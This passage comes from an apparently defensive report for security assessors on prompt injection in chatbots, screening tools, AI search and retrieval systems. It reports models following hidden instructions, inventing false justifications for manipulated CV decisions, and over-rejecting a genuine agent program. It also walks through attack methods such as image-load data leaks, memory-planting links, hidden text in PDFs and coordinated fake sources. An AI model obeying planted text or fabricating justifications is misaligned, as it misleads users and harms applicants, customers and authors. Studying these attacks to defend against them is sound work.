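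Meta blamed a bug in separate code that failed to verify the email address properly. If so, this was hardly prompt injection, since the assistant carried out an ordinary request that other software should have refused. The distinction matters little to an assessor, because an attacker can open another customer's record with either an ordinary request or an injected instruction unless software checks every request against the signed-in customer's identity.

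**Transcripts.** People who were not in a conversation may later read the chatbot's output in a transcript. In August 2025, researchers at the news site Cybernews got Lena, Lenovo's support chatbot, to include web code in a reply. According to the AI Incident Database, when a human support agent opened the conversation, the agent's browser would run the code and send the researchers a session cookie, the token that keeps a person logged in. *Lenovo’s Customer Service AI Chatbot Got Tricked Into Revealing Sensitive Information* (Fisher, 2025) explains that an attacker with that cookie could enter the support system without a password and read live chats. *Flaw in Too-Trusting Lenovo Chatbot Could Have Let Hackers In* (Security Boulevard, 2025) reports that Lenovo has since taken steps to protect its systems. The attack worked because the chat software ran the model's text output as code.

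Chatbots that email transcripts can send them to strangers. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, describes how the security researcher Inti De Ceukelaire used this feature to make companies' chatbots send phishing emails from the companies' own support addresses. De Ceukelaire earned over $50,000 in rewards from a few weekends of testing customer-service chatbots.

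### The Agentforce flaw

In the Salesforce case from the previous section, a stranger's text reached an assistant that only employees used. Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for AI agents, and many companies connect it to a public enquiry form called Web-to-Lead. *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025) reposts the account by Noma Labs, the research team that found the flaw.

Anyone who could open a company's form could submit the text without an account. Salesforce stored it with the company's other sales enquiries, and it had no effect until an employee asked Agentforce to deal with that enquiry. The request was routine, and the employee had no reason to suspect that the reply would leak other people's email addresses.

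The researchers paid $5 for the expired domain that received the addresses. Noma Labs rated the flaw's severity 9.4 out of 10, but its account describes a demonstration and reports no theft by criminals. The team reported the flaw on 28 July 2025 and published it on 25 September. Salesforce blocked links to untrusted domains and, according to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*, also regained control of the expired one.

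In August, Salesforce also began requiring a person's confirmation before Agentforce took certain actions, such as resetting a password or cancelling an order. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* give prompt injection as the reason. Such confirmation would not have prevented this leak, because the data left when an image loaded, and nobody had to approve loading an image.

Companies still needed public forms to receive enquiries, so the entry point remained open. In April 2026, OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) recorded that another firm, Capsule Security, had again extracted data from Agentforce through a public form. This time the data left by email, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026). Salesforce's earlier fix had dealt with untrusted web addresses, but the agent could still send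 data by email. Capsule found a similar flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, where text in a SharePoint form could cause an agent to email customer data to an attacker. Microsoft and Salesforce both issued patches.

### Recommendations planted in memory

Many chatbots now save facts about a user and add them to later conversations, so one successful injection can affect answers weeks later. Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to exploit this for marketing. Links on their websites and in their emails, often behind a button offering to summarise a page with AI, opened the reader's assistant with a pre-filled message. The message contained a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

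Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct messages of this kind from 31 companies. The companies were real businesses in fields including health, finance and law, and one sold security products. They did not need technical skill, because ready-made website plugins create the buttons.

These are counts of attempts. Microsoft showed on a made-up website that one click could add an entry to an assistant's memory, but it did not measure how many people's assistants had saved such an entry or given different advice as a result. The technique's success varied between assistants and over time. Microsoft's examples of harm, such as a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions on a biased recommendation, are hypothetical. Still, a user would have trouble noticing a slight preference for one supplier, and it could last until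 somebody deleted the entry.

Training a model to distrust web pages and tool results does little against prefilled links, because the text the company wrote arrives as the user's own message. Microsoft says it has added protections to its Copilot assistant and could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours. It advises users to check where such links lead and to review their saved memories. Security teams can search company email for links that open an assistant with instructions about memory.

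### Questions for an assessor

A chatbot is a low risk when an attacker can affect only their own conversation and the operator's bill, and a high risk when the attacker can reach another person's data, money, screen or later conversations. These questions help to tell which applies.

1. **Can anyone other than the user write text that the chatbot reads?** Ask it about a customer review, a payment description or an enquiry from the public form. If it knows the details, outsiders can reach it.
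2. **Where does the application keep the conversation history?** If the browser supplies it and the server does not verify it, assume that any visitor can write system messages.
3. **What decides whose records the chatbot may read or change?** The developer should be able to point to code that compares each request with the signed-in customer's identity.
4. **Who else receives the output?** Include support staff, people who get emailed transcripts, and the public. Their software should display the chatbot's text without running any code in it.
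5. **Where can data go?** Check links, images and email separately, and find out who removes expired domains from the approved list.
6. **What carries over into the next conversation?** Shared memory is a high risk if any customer can write to it. With personal memory, check whether a prefilled link can add an entry and whether the user can find and delete it.
7. **Can staff see everything the model received?** Only two of the 15 plugins that copied website content showed it in their logs. With the others, an operator could see a strange answer without being able to find the review that caused it.

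## Tools that read CVs, papers, emails and adverts

Employers, conferences, email users and advertising companies use language models to summarise, score or sort documents. The document's author usually gains from a favourable result, such as an interview, an accepted paper or an approved advert. As with the CV screener described earlier, a wrong judgement does harm even if the tool cannot leak or change anything. The person harmed is often someone who never sees the document, such as an honest candidate who misses the interview.

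### Text that software reads and people do not

A PDF file consists largely of instructions to draw certain characters at a certain place on the page, in a certain font, size and colour. A document tool often extracts only the characters, so white letters on a white page, letters too small to read and letters placed beyond the page's edge all reach the model as ordinary text. Tools can also pick up hidden text from emails and web pages, whose code can contain comments and elements that never appear on screen. A font can pair characters with the wrong shapes, so that a person reads one sentence on the page and the software extracts another.

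Extraction also removes evidence that text was hidden. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) points out that a filter that receives only the extracted text has no information about its colour or position. The filter has only the wording to go on, so it can't distinguish a hidden list of programming languages from a visible one.

Hiding the text helps an attacker because a recruiter who opens the CV sees nothing odd, and a person who checks the model's verdict does so without seeing everything the model read. However, the model is no more likely to follow a hidden instruction than a visible one.

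### Hidden instructions in scientific papers

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in papers on arXiv, a website where scientists post work before peer review. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for more and counted 18 such papers. Ten asked for a positive review, three for a recommendation to accept, and two for both. The other three outlined strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention.

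The search found no papers with hidden instructions on four other preprint sites, but it could only find text left in public versions. An author could submit a paper with a hidden instruction to a conference, then remove the instruction before posting the paper online. The count also covers only attempts, so it does not show whether any of the 18 papers got a better review.

Experiments show that the technique can work. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review 898 papers from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, with and without an instruction concealed by a misleading font. With the instruction, a substantial share of the papers that had scored below 8 out of 10 rose to 8 or more, although some model families were far more vulnerable than others. The reviewer's prompt also matters, since the hidden text made no difference when Lin explicitly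 asked for critical comments.

A small average change in score can make a reviewing tool look safer than it is. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested several AI review systems on manipulated papers. The system with the smallest average change still had widely scattered results, with a standard deviation of 1.85 points in its own scores. Another system barely reacted, probably because it gave nearly every paper between 4 and 6. A third may have held up better because its final reviewer never received the injected instruction.

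ICLR's 2026 policy classed hidden instructions to models as research misconduct, Li and colleagues report. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, used hidden text itself to catch reviewers who broke its rules. Some ICML 2026 reviewers had agreed not to use language models at all. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain how the organisers enforced that promise:

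1. For each paper, they drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000.
2. They hid an instruction in the PDF telling a model to include both phrases in its review.
3. They searched the reviews for the phrases and inspected every match by hand, in case a reviewer had merely mentioned finding the hidden text.

The organisers flagged 795 reviews, about 1 percent of the total, by 506 reviewers. They rejected 497 papers, about 2 percent of submissions, because each paper's designated reviewer under the conference's reciprocal reviewing scheme had broken the rule. They estimated the probability that they had wrongly flagged at least one review at 0.0001.

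The method catches only careless rule-breakers, because it was public knowledge for almost the whole review period and a reviewer could remove the instruction or rewrite the model's text. But ICML's figures are strong evidence that hidden text works outside a laboratory. Most models followed the instruction more than 80 percent of the time in tests shortly before the submission deadline, and hundreds of reviewers then submitted the resulting text. The instruction was harmless, however, and models may be more likely to resist one that asks for a higher score.

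### Hidden text in CVs

In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden text in 196,682 real CVs from the recruitment platform hireEZ. They flagged 2,030, or about 1 percent. More than 90 percent of those contained only hidden keywords, such as extra skills or phrases copied from the job advert. The rest, roughly 140 CVs or one in 1,400 of the total, contained an instruction to a model.

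Hidden keywords are not strictly prompt injection, because they don't instruct the model to do anything. Applicants were already using them in 2019, when most screening software simply matched words. Zhang and colleagues suggest that keywords remain more reliable than instructions because many systems first sort a CV into fields such as "skills" and "education", where an instruction may get lost. In the dataset covering the longest period, the share of CVs with hidden text was between 0.6 and 0.8 percent until 2023, rose to about 1.2 percent in 2024 and fell to 0.67 percent by late 2025.

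The true rate could be lower or higher than 1 percent. The researchers estimate that about one in seven flagged CVs was innocent, with hidden text left over from a template or file conversion. They found no hidden text in 100 CVs that had passed both detectors, but a sample that small cannot rule out a miss rate of nearly 3 percent, which would mean the detectors missed more hidden text than they found. The study has no data on whether any of the applicants got an interview.

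Controlled tests give some idea of what an applicant could gain. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, asked two models to rank ten invented candidates for an IT support job, then added one sentence to one CV. The sentence was either praise for the candidate or an instruction to rank that candidate first. They used one pool in which all ten candidates had five years of experience, and another in which half had five years and half had ten. The table shows the average number of places gained.

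| Model | Added sentence | Candidate in an equal pool | Less experienced candidate in a mixed pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Praise | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Instruction | 4.1 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Praise | 0.6 | None |
| GPT-4o-mini | Instruction | 2.4 | 2.6 |

A gain of 6.5 places would take someone from eighth to first or second. The benefit shrank as more candidates added the sentence. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it almost disappeared once about 80 percent of a pool of equal candidates had added it. At the rates Zhang and colleagues found, most applicants who try this will compete with few others who did the same, which is when it works best.

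Both of those models are now old, but newer ones can still fail. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, put instructions in invented CVs and tested four models. Without protection, three of them often followed the instructions, at rates of up to about 96 percent. Warning the model and marking off the CV's text could bring compliance below 6 percent, but Nemotron-3-Ultra kept complying. The tests did not include an adaptive attacker, who changes the attack after seeing how the defence responds.

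Roy and colleagues also found that 93 attacks, made through CVs or by staff without the necessary permission, reversed a model's decision. All 93 introduced a fault into the model's written justification, for example by recording a missing qualification as present. An employer who later audits such a decision may therefore find a record that appears to support it.

### False warnings in email summaries

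Anyone who can send an email can include instructions for the recipient's summarising tool. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes a demonstration against Google's Gemini assistant in Gmail, in which the sender hid an instruction in an ordinary-looking message. When the recipient asked for a summary, Gemini added a warning that the recipient's password had been stolen, with a phone number to call. The email needed no link or attachment, so a spam filter had little to detect.

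Google had published defences against similar attacks reported in 2024, but this one still worked in July 2025. Google said it had no evidence that attackers had used it and was rolling out further protections, according to Tom's Guide.

In January 2026, the security company Permiso reported a similar flaw in Microsoft's Copilot. Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* compares three ways of summarising the same kind of email. The "Summarize" button in Outlook refused an obvious injection but behaved less predictably when the email was longer and more realistic. Copilot's chat pane in Outlook was usually more cautious. Copilot in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program, was the most likely to add the attacker's text to a normal summary. In some tests, the link in the attacker's false alert also carried information from recent internal messages, and clicking it could have sent that information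 to the attacker.

Permiso, which sells security products, gives examples but no success rates. However, Microsoft confirmed the behaviour and finished distributing a fix on 11 March. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 7.1 out of 10 and lists it as not exploited.

A false alert in a summary, like the phishing message in bunq's app, is more believable because it appears in a program the recipient trusts. The recipient may also have asked for the summary to avoid reading the original message.

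In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced an email filter that quarantines messages it classifies with high confidence as containing an injection. The filter is on by default for customers with certain business plans. The notice gives no detection rate, so customers cannot tell from it how many attacks would still reach Copilot.

### An advert aimed at an automated reviewer

Advertising platforms use automated review to keep out scams, which gives scammers a reason to write instructions for the reviewer. In December 2025, Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a web page that advertised military-style glasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page's code contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advert, most of them invisible to visitors.

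If the attempt had worked, the platform would have shown a fraudulent advert to its users. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such text fooled an ad checker in real use, so there is no known loss or fix to report. The page is evidence that scammers are trying the technique. A platform can reduce its risk by also checking facts that the advert's wording cannot change, such as who is paying for it and where its "buy" button leads.

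### Traps and helpful instructions

One researcher defended a hidden instruction in their paper as a "counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI". The defence has some merit, since the text has no effect on a reviewer who reads the paper personally. But Lin observes that a real trap would use a neutral instruction to reveal the use of a model without helping the author. The instructions in the 18 papers all asked for favourable treatment. Some venues also permit reviewers to use models, and an undeserved score puts honest papers at a disadvantage even if the reviewer broke the rules first.

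Lin nevertheless hesitates to assume deliberate fraud. Several papers contained almost identical wording, which suggests that authors copied it from one another, perhaps without much thought. Lin therefore classes the behaviour as a "questionable research practice", which is less serious than proven misconduct.

ICML's phrases come much closer to a fair trap, because they reveal that a reviewer used a model but contain no instruction to change the score. Even a neutral trap can hurt an innocent author, though. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that NeurIPS also hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers in 2026. Sören Auer, a computer scientist, converted a paper into a Word document, saw the instruction and initially rejected the paper, believing that its authors had put it there. Auer withdrew the objection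 after finding hidden instructions in a second paper and reading about them online. An assessor who finds hidden text should check the author's original file before accusing anyone.

Some instructions to models are open and useful. Unit 42's article on injection begins with a visible notice asking AI agents to treat its examples as educational and not to follow them. A medicine's manufacturer might likewise ask summarisers to keep the dosage warning, which would help the reader. But it could ask them in the same way to mention its awards or leave out a side effect. Khodayari and Acharya (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, note that site owners and contributors, as well as attackers, can embed instructions in web pages.

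A reasonable test is whether the reader, having seen the instruction, would still want the tool to follow it. Most people would want the dosage warning. The tool can include it because it is relevant to the reader's request, without giving the manufacturer any authority over the summary. If the tool also tells the reader that the page contains a request to summarisers, they can judge that request themselves.

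### Three checks and what they miss

**The assessor should compare the text the tool extracts with the text a person can see on the page**, using the same extraction software as the tool. Lin suggests automating this with optical character recognition, which reads text from an image of the page. Zhang and colleagues built two detectors on the same principle. The cheaper one looks for signs such as tiny or background-coloured text, then uses a model to assess whether the passage seems deliberate. It took 1.35 seconds and cost about a hundredth of a cent per CV, and an estimated 86 percent of its flags were correct. Two general-purpose detectors that read only the extracted text found 5 and 7 percent of the manipulated CVs in a test set. A third found 87 percent, but fewer than one in a hundred of its flags was correct.

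This comparison cannot find an instruction that the author left visible. In *ResumeShield*, Barach (2026) tested a CV filter, and every injection that escaped detection was in plain view. A person might notice a visible instruction on a one-page CV but could easily miss it in the appendix of a long paper. The comparison also flags harmless leftovers from templates and file conversion, so a flag should prompt a closer look, not automatic rejection.

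An assessor can measure the effect of a suspect passage by scoring the document with and without it, keeping everything else the same. Each version needs several runs because a model's scores vary. Barach's benchmark counts a rise of more than 10 points out of 100 as a successful attack, but a smaller rise should matter to an employer if it lifts a candidate over the cut-off. For a tool that ranks candidates, the test needs a realistic pool of other CVs.

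The assessor can run this test only on a passage they already suspect. Removing a genuine qualification should also lower the score, so a change doesn't prove manipulation. The tool may be unsafe even if the score holds steady, as with the review system that gave almost everything a score between 4 and 6. A useful control is to remove a real qualification. If the score still doesn't change, the tool is insensitive to the evidence it is supposed to judge.

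A person should be involved in consequential decisions and work from the original document, because the model's account of it may be persuasive but wrong. In *Trojan Horses in Recruiting*, Wirth (2026) tested two versions of a model on three invented applicants for a data science job. The weakest CV, from a supermarket cashier with a business degree, contained a hidden instruction that made both versions recommend that applicant. The standard version invented experience with Python, which a recruiter could disprove from the CV. The version that reasons before answering argued that a native German speaker would fit in best at the company's Mannheim office, which is much harder to refute. This small case study shows that a model can produce such an argument, but not how often it would.

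A human reviewer often sees only the shortlist, so they miss the candidate whom a manipulated CV displaced. Reading a random sample of rejected applications in full can reveal some of these mistakes. Human review is less practical for email summaries, which exist to save people from reading every message. A recipient who sees a security alert in a summary should ignore its link and phone number and check the account directly.

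## Web crawlers and AI search

A web page can mislead many more people than a job applicant's hidden line, which reaches one employer at a time, because search companies use copies of the page to answer questions from people who never open it. They collect these copies with a web crawler, a program that downloads pages automatically, usually before anyone has asked a question the pages could answer.

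### From page to answer

Suppose a small hotel's website contains a hidden line telling AI systems to recommend it above its rivals. This is a realistic case, since *hidden prompts in html* describes restaurant and hotel websites with hidden text that seems designed to influence AI reviews. The line might reach a traveller like this:

1. **Fetching.** The crawler requests the page. The server returns the page's code, known as HTML, together with headers, which are fields of technical information that a browser doesn't display.
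2. **Conversion.** Software extracts text from the HTML. As with a PDF, it may keep the hidden line and discard the formatting that hid it. An instruction in a header reaches a model only if the software passes the headers on.
3. **Classification or summary.** A model may label the page's topic, check it for spam, summarise it or rate its relevance to likely searches. No user is present. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) raises the possibility that site owners could run a similar model themselves and adjust their pages until it rates them highly.
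4. **Storage.** The search company saves the text, title and labels in an index. If the hotel removes the hidden line, the old copy can stay in the index until the crawler returns.
5. **Answer.** Days later, a traveller asks an AI assistant for a hotel. The search system selects some pages and adds their text to the context, and a model writes one answer from them.

Some systems skip the third step or fetch pages only when a user asks. Where both models are present, an injection that misleads the model writing the answer spoils that answer, while an injection that misleads the earlier model can produce a wrong label that affects every later search. In the second case, a log of the traveller's conversation would show only a page with a high rating, so an assessor needs the logs from both steps.

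Companies crawl the web to collect training data as well as to build search indexes, and people often confuse the two uses. Deleting a page does not undo its effect on a model already trained on it, whereas a page in a search index matters only when the system retrieves it. In February 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a false article about tech journalists' success at eating hot dogs and got ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews to repeat it, as he told Scientific American in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) covers the experiment under the heading of training data. But a reader commenting there, quoting the chatbot Grok, put the delay between publication and repetition at about 24 hours, which suggests the systems found the article through search, because companies don't retrain their models that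 fast.

### Google's study of the public web

In April 2026, Google published a study of prompt injections that people have placed on web pages. The researchers used Common Crawl, a public archive that releases a snapshot of 2–3 billion pages each month, and first searched it for well-known attack phrases. Most of the matches were harmless, such as security articles that quote an injection to explain it. The researchers therefore used Google's model Gemini to assess the intent of each suspicious passage and whether it belonged with the rest of the page, and people then reviewed the results.

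The researchers sorted most of what remained into six categories:

- **Pranks.** Some pages told AI assistants to change their tone. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* mentions one that wanted them to tweet like a baby bird.
- **Guidance to summarisers.** Some authors asked for extra context in any summary, such as a reminder to check the facts, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.
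- **Search promotion.** Businesses told assistants to favour them over competitors. One elaborate example seemed to come from an automated marketing tool.
- **Deterring AI readers.** Many pages simply told AI systems to stay away. One tried to lure them to a second page that sends text without end, probably to waste their resources.
- **Theft.** A small number of pages sought private data. The example Google shows was the site author's own experiment.
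- **Destruction.** Several pages told AI assistants to delete all the files on the user's computer. Google thought the example it examined was unlikely to succeed.

Google found little sophistication in the attacks and no large-scale use of the data-theft techniques that security researchers had already published in 2025. However, the malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

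A search for known phrases misses unusual wording. Common Crawl also contains little social media, because it skips sites that require a login or refuse crawlers. Google promised a separate study of social media but does not appear to have published one as of early December 2026. Most importantly, the study counted attempts and did not measure whether any AI system followed the injected instructions, so an assessor can't use it to estimate how often such text does harm.

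### Forcepoint's ten pages

In the same week, the security company Forcepoint published *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, in which Sewani describes ten live pages. One gave AI agents with access to payments full directions for sending $5,000 through PayPal, and another was written to steer them to a donation link. Others were written to obtain a secret key, delete what may have been backups, or promote the page author's consulting work.

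Sewani writes that in every case "a real-world action executes", but names no victim and shows no AI system carrying out any of the instructions. Some of the supposed attackers also look like bloggers or hobbyists. The page that sought a secret key told the model not to reveal "the flag", a term for the hidden answer in a hacking contest. Another page asked for a poem about corn. A third labelled its instruction "AI funnies". Sewani interprets this label as a disguise, but it could equally be an accurate description.

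Sewani also attributes the similar wording on different sites to organised tooling, but copying would explain it just as well. In the injections Khodayari and Acharya collected, 54 templates accounted for 95 percent, but they found no sign of coordination.

### How common injections are and how often they work

Khodayari and Acharya's study gives counts, which Google's does not. They searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion pages, for 3,963 phrases and checked the matches by hand. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, about one page in 124,000. Site operators had written 81 percent of the injections themselves. Another 18 percent were in material that sites publish for others, such as job adverts, and 2 percent were in comments and other posts by users.

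These figures are a minimum, since this search also relied on known phrases. An ordinary user would rarely come across such a page, but a crawler that collects billions of pages would copy thousands of them. The injections tend to last. The Internet Archive had year-old copies of most of the pages, and 66 percent of those copies already contained an injection.

Khodayari and Acharya used two search services for internet-connected machines to expand their collection to 15,387 injections. More than half were meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense. About a tenth were meant to improve a reputation, for example by demanding a positive review or a citation. Only 13 were meant to steal data.

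The researchers tested 100 of the injections by asking 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four formats, which made 5,200 runs. The models followed the injection in 81 runs, or 1.6 percent. The rate was 3.9 percent for plain text and 1.1 percent for HTML, perhaps because HTML shows the model that a passage was hidden. But a fifth of the HTML runs ended in an error, often because the page was too long for the model, so the lower rate overstates how much HTML protects against injections. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway.

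Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* reports a smaller test of finished products. One of the twelve assistants obeyed a hidden instruction, and three warned the user. The low rate in the larger study applies to the crude, widely copied text now on the web. Someone who wrote an instruction for one particular crawler and tested it first might succeed much more often.

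### Manipulating AI search answers

A business can influence an AI assistant's recommendations without giving it any instruction. Search engine optimisation (SEO) means changing a website so that it ranks higher in search results. Its newer counterpart, generative engine optimisation (GEO), aims to get a page's content into AI-written answers. *SCI-Defense* (2026) reports that the researchers who introduced GEO found that adding citations, quotations or statistics to a page made it up to about 40 percent more visible in such answers.

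Dishonest GEO often consists of false evidence, which is not strictly prompt injection. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, compared it with hidden instructions in a controlled experiment:

1. They wrote 44 questions that called for a recommendation in health, finance, law or consumer technology, and chose a product or service for the imaginary attacker to promote in each case.
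2. They saved real Google results and replaced either the first result or the first three with fabricated ones. Only the models under test received these, so no real user was exposed.
3. They gave the results to 13 models, which could search again before answering.
4. Another model judged whether each answer recommended the attacker's choice.

The table shows how often the attack succeeded, on average and against the most vulnerable model.

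| Planted material | Average of 13 models | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false evidence | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| False claim in the search result's short description, but not on the page | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| One page that poses as an institution | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three pages that seem to agree independently | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| An official-looking page, a review that cites it and a forum post that cites both | 37.2% | 65.9% |

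These models almost never followed a hidden instruction, but many accepted claims on which several sources agreed. Attacks succeeded more often as the number of different sources increased, but repeating the same source did not raise the success rate. A good score for resistance to prompt injection therefore does not tell a buyer whether a product's recommendations are reliable.

Success rates across all six attacks varied widely by model: 31.4 percent for Gemini-3-Flash, 0.8 percent for GPT-5.4-mini and zero for Claude-Sonnet-4.6. But a model can resist attacks because it rejects too much. In a side test about add-ons for AI agents, Claude-Sonnet-4.6 rejected a genuine agent program, OpenClaw, in eight of ten cases with no attack present. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 made the opposite mistake, accepting fabricated add-ons in 17 of 18 cases.

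The experiment assumed that the planted pages had already reached the top of the search results, but getting them there is a large part of an attacker's work. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer evidence in *GEOHunter* that paid content does reach the top. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a Chinese GEO vendor and identified the accounts that published them. They then traced a network of 3,755 accounts on three Chinese content platforms by searching for other clients that those accounts promoted.

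In October 2026, the researchers asked nine American and Chinese assistants the kinds of questions that the network's articles were written to answer. Of the cited pages that the researchers could retrieve, between 4.5 and 20 percent came from the network. The lower figure counts only pages by known network accounts, while the higher one counts any page that names the client, including honest coverage. Neither figure applies to AI answers in general, because the researchers chose questions that the network had targeted.

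In a second test, eight assistants named the network's clients in 52 percent of answers, compared with 68 percent for the leading brands in the same categories. That is high for little-known companies, but nobody knows how often the assistants would have named them without the articles. One case shows a campaign's influence more clearly. When asked to rank road bikes, Baidu's assistant Wenxin twice described "one king and four queens", with a client of the network as king. More than half of the references behind its answers had the client's name or that ranking in their titles.

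A Chinese consumer-rights broadcast in March 2026 provides stronger evidence of cause and effect. It featured a GEO service that, within days, got major assistants to recommend a nonexistent product as the best of its kind. China's internet regulator then launched a campaign against AI misuse, including malicious GEO. Tang and colleagues point out that the authorities have targeted individual vendors and articles but have not described the operations that publish such articles on a large scale.

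Search companies also have trouble deciding what to remove. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) cites evidence that they filter out traditional search spam before the model reads it, but that material aimed at the model still works. A paid article looks much like an ordinary one, so Tang and colleagues recommend looking for coordinated accounts as well as suspicious text. Some tactics are hard to condemn. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a shop that claims to sell "the best and cheapest smartphones" because customers search for those words. Conventional SEO encourages this, and a search company could object only by showing that the claim is false.

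### Site owners who write to AI readers

Many site owners who place instructions on their pages are trying to protect their work. Khodayari and Acharya counted 4,093 injections meant to protect personal information or copyright, and 3,096 meant to expose AI bots, for instance by getting them to include a telltale word in a form.

The owners' case rests on consent. The usual way to refuse a crawler is robots.txt, a file that states which crawlers may visit which parts of a site, but crawlers can ignore it. An earlier Search Engine World test found that nine of twelve AI crawlers did. Go Make Things' *poisoning the ai well* says that blocking crawlers individually is also impractical because some don't identify themselves, others reveal their addresses only after they have copied most of the web, and new ones keep appearing. ericwbailey.website's *consent llm scrapers and poisoning the well*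 therefore proposes ending each blog post with a hidden instruction that would make a model generate a huge amount of useless text, to make copying the site expensive. Go Make Things has adopted the idea.

The complaint about consent is reasonable, but putting instructions to AI models in a page is a poor remedy. By the time a model reads the instruction, the crawler has already copied the page, and Khodayari and Acharya's results suggest that the model will probably ignore it. If the model obeys, a reader who wanted a summary may not get one. The instruction also looks like an attack to security software. One of Forcepoint's ten pages contained a hidden notice that the copyright owner had forbidden AI systems to answer questions about it. Forcepoint listed the page's address as a sign of attack and blocks such addresses for its customers, so the site may have lost human visitors.

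Guidance to summarisers is easier to defend. Google considers a request to add useful context harmless, but warns that the same method could add misinformation or send readers to another site. The test suggested for the medicine manufacturer also applies here, which is whether a reader who had seen the instruction would still want the tool to follow it. The reader would want it to follow a reminder to check the facts, but not an order to praise the hotel.

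That test doesn't settle requests that crawlers keep out, because a reader may want a summary that the owner has a right to refuse. The crawler's operator should deal with permission before fetching the page, by identifying the crawler honestly and obeying robots.txt. An owner who needs more than a request can put the material behind a login. Khodayari and Acharya argue for a better, enforceable standard that lets publishers state how AI systems may use their pages.

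## Retrieval-augmented generation

Many organisations apply the method used in AI search to their own collections, such as policies, support tickets, shared files and email. An attacker who can add a document to such a collection needs no access to the model or the chat window. The attack works only if the search retrieves that document from among what may be millions of others and the model then acts on it.

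### From document to answer

*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the security of each part of a RAG system. For example, an employer's assistant might answer staff questions from company policies, a shared wiki and each employee's mail. Its software first copies the documents and extracts their text, a step called ingestion. It then splits the text into passages, because a whole handbook covers too many subjects to match any one question well.

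An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Here one vector stands for a whole passage, whereas the embeddings inside a language model stand for single tokens. When an employee asks a question q, the system embeds that too and compares it with each passage d, usually by cosine similarity:

sim(q, d) = E(q) · E(d) / (‖E(q)‖ ‖E(d)‖)

E is the embedding model. The score is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction, and it falls as the angle between them grows. The system keeps the k passages with the highest scores. Some systems then use a reranker, a model that compares the question with each of these passages more closely. The application combines the chosen passages with the system prompt and the question, and the language model writes an answer.

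| Step | Who can supply text | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | Anyone who can edit a source, and outsiders who send emails, file tickets or write a web page that the software copies | Formatting that hid some of the text, and whether a document was a draft or an approved policy |
| Splitting | Nobody new | The author's name or a warning, if it falls in a different passage |
| Embedding | Nobody new | Who wrote the passage and whether it is true |
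| Retrieval | The user, and sometimes a model that rewrites the question | Genuine passages that a planted one pushes out of the top k |
| Assembly | The developer, through the system prompt | The boundaries between sources, and any record of authorship that the application leaves out |
| Answer | The model | Which passage led to which sentence, unless the answer has reliable citations |

Splitting documents into passages loses more information about who wrote what than any other step. A long email might become ten passages, only one of which includes the sender's address. Developers can prevent this by storing the source, author and permissions with every passage and keeping them through to the last step. Authorship can still be recorded wrongly later. If an employee pastes the assistant's answer into the wiki, the next round of ingestion labels it as the employee's work, even if it repeats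 an outsider's claim.

### Retrieved, then followed

An attack succeeds only if the system retrieves the planted passage and the model follows its instructions. If employees ask N questions, the system retrieves the passage for a share r of them, and the model follows the instructions in a share f of those cases, then the attack affects N × r × f answers.

Suppose, using invented figures, that staff ask 10,000 questions a month and 2 percent of them, or 200, retrieve a planted passage. If the model follows the passage in 5 percent of those cases, it affects 10 answers a month. That total is the relevant measure if the passage causes bad advice about parental leave, but a single leak of confidential files may be enough to cause serious harm, and with ten expected each month, at least one is almost certain.

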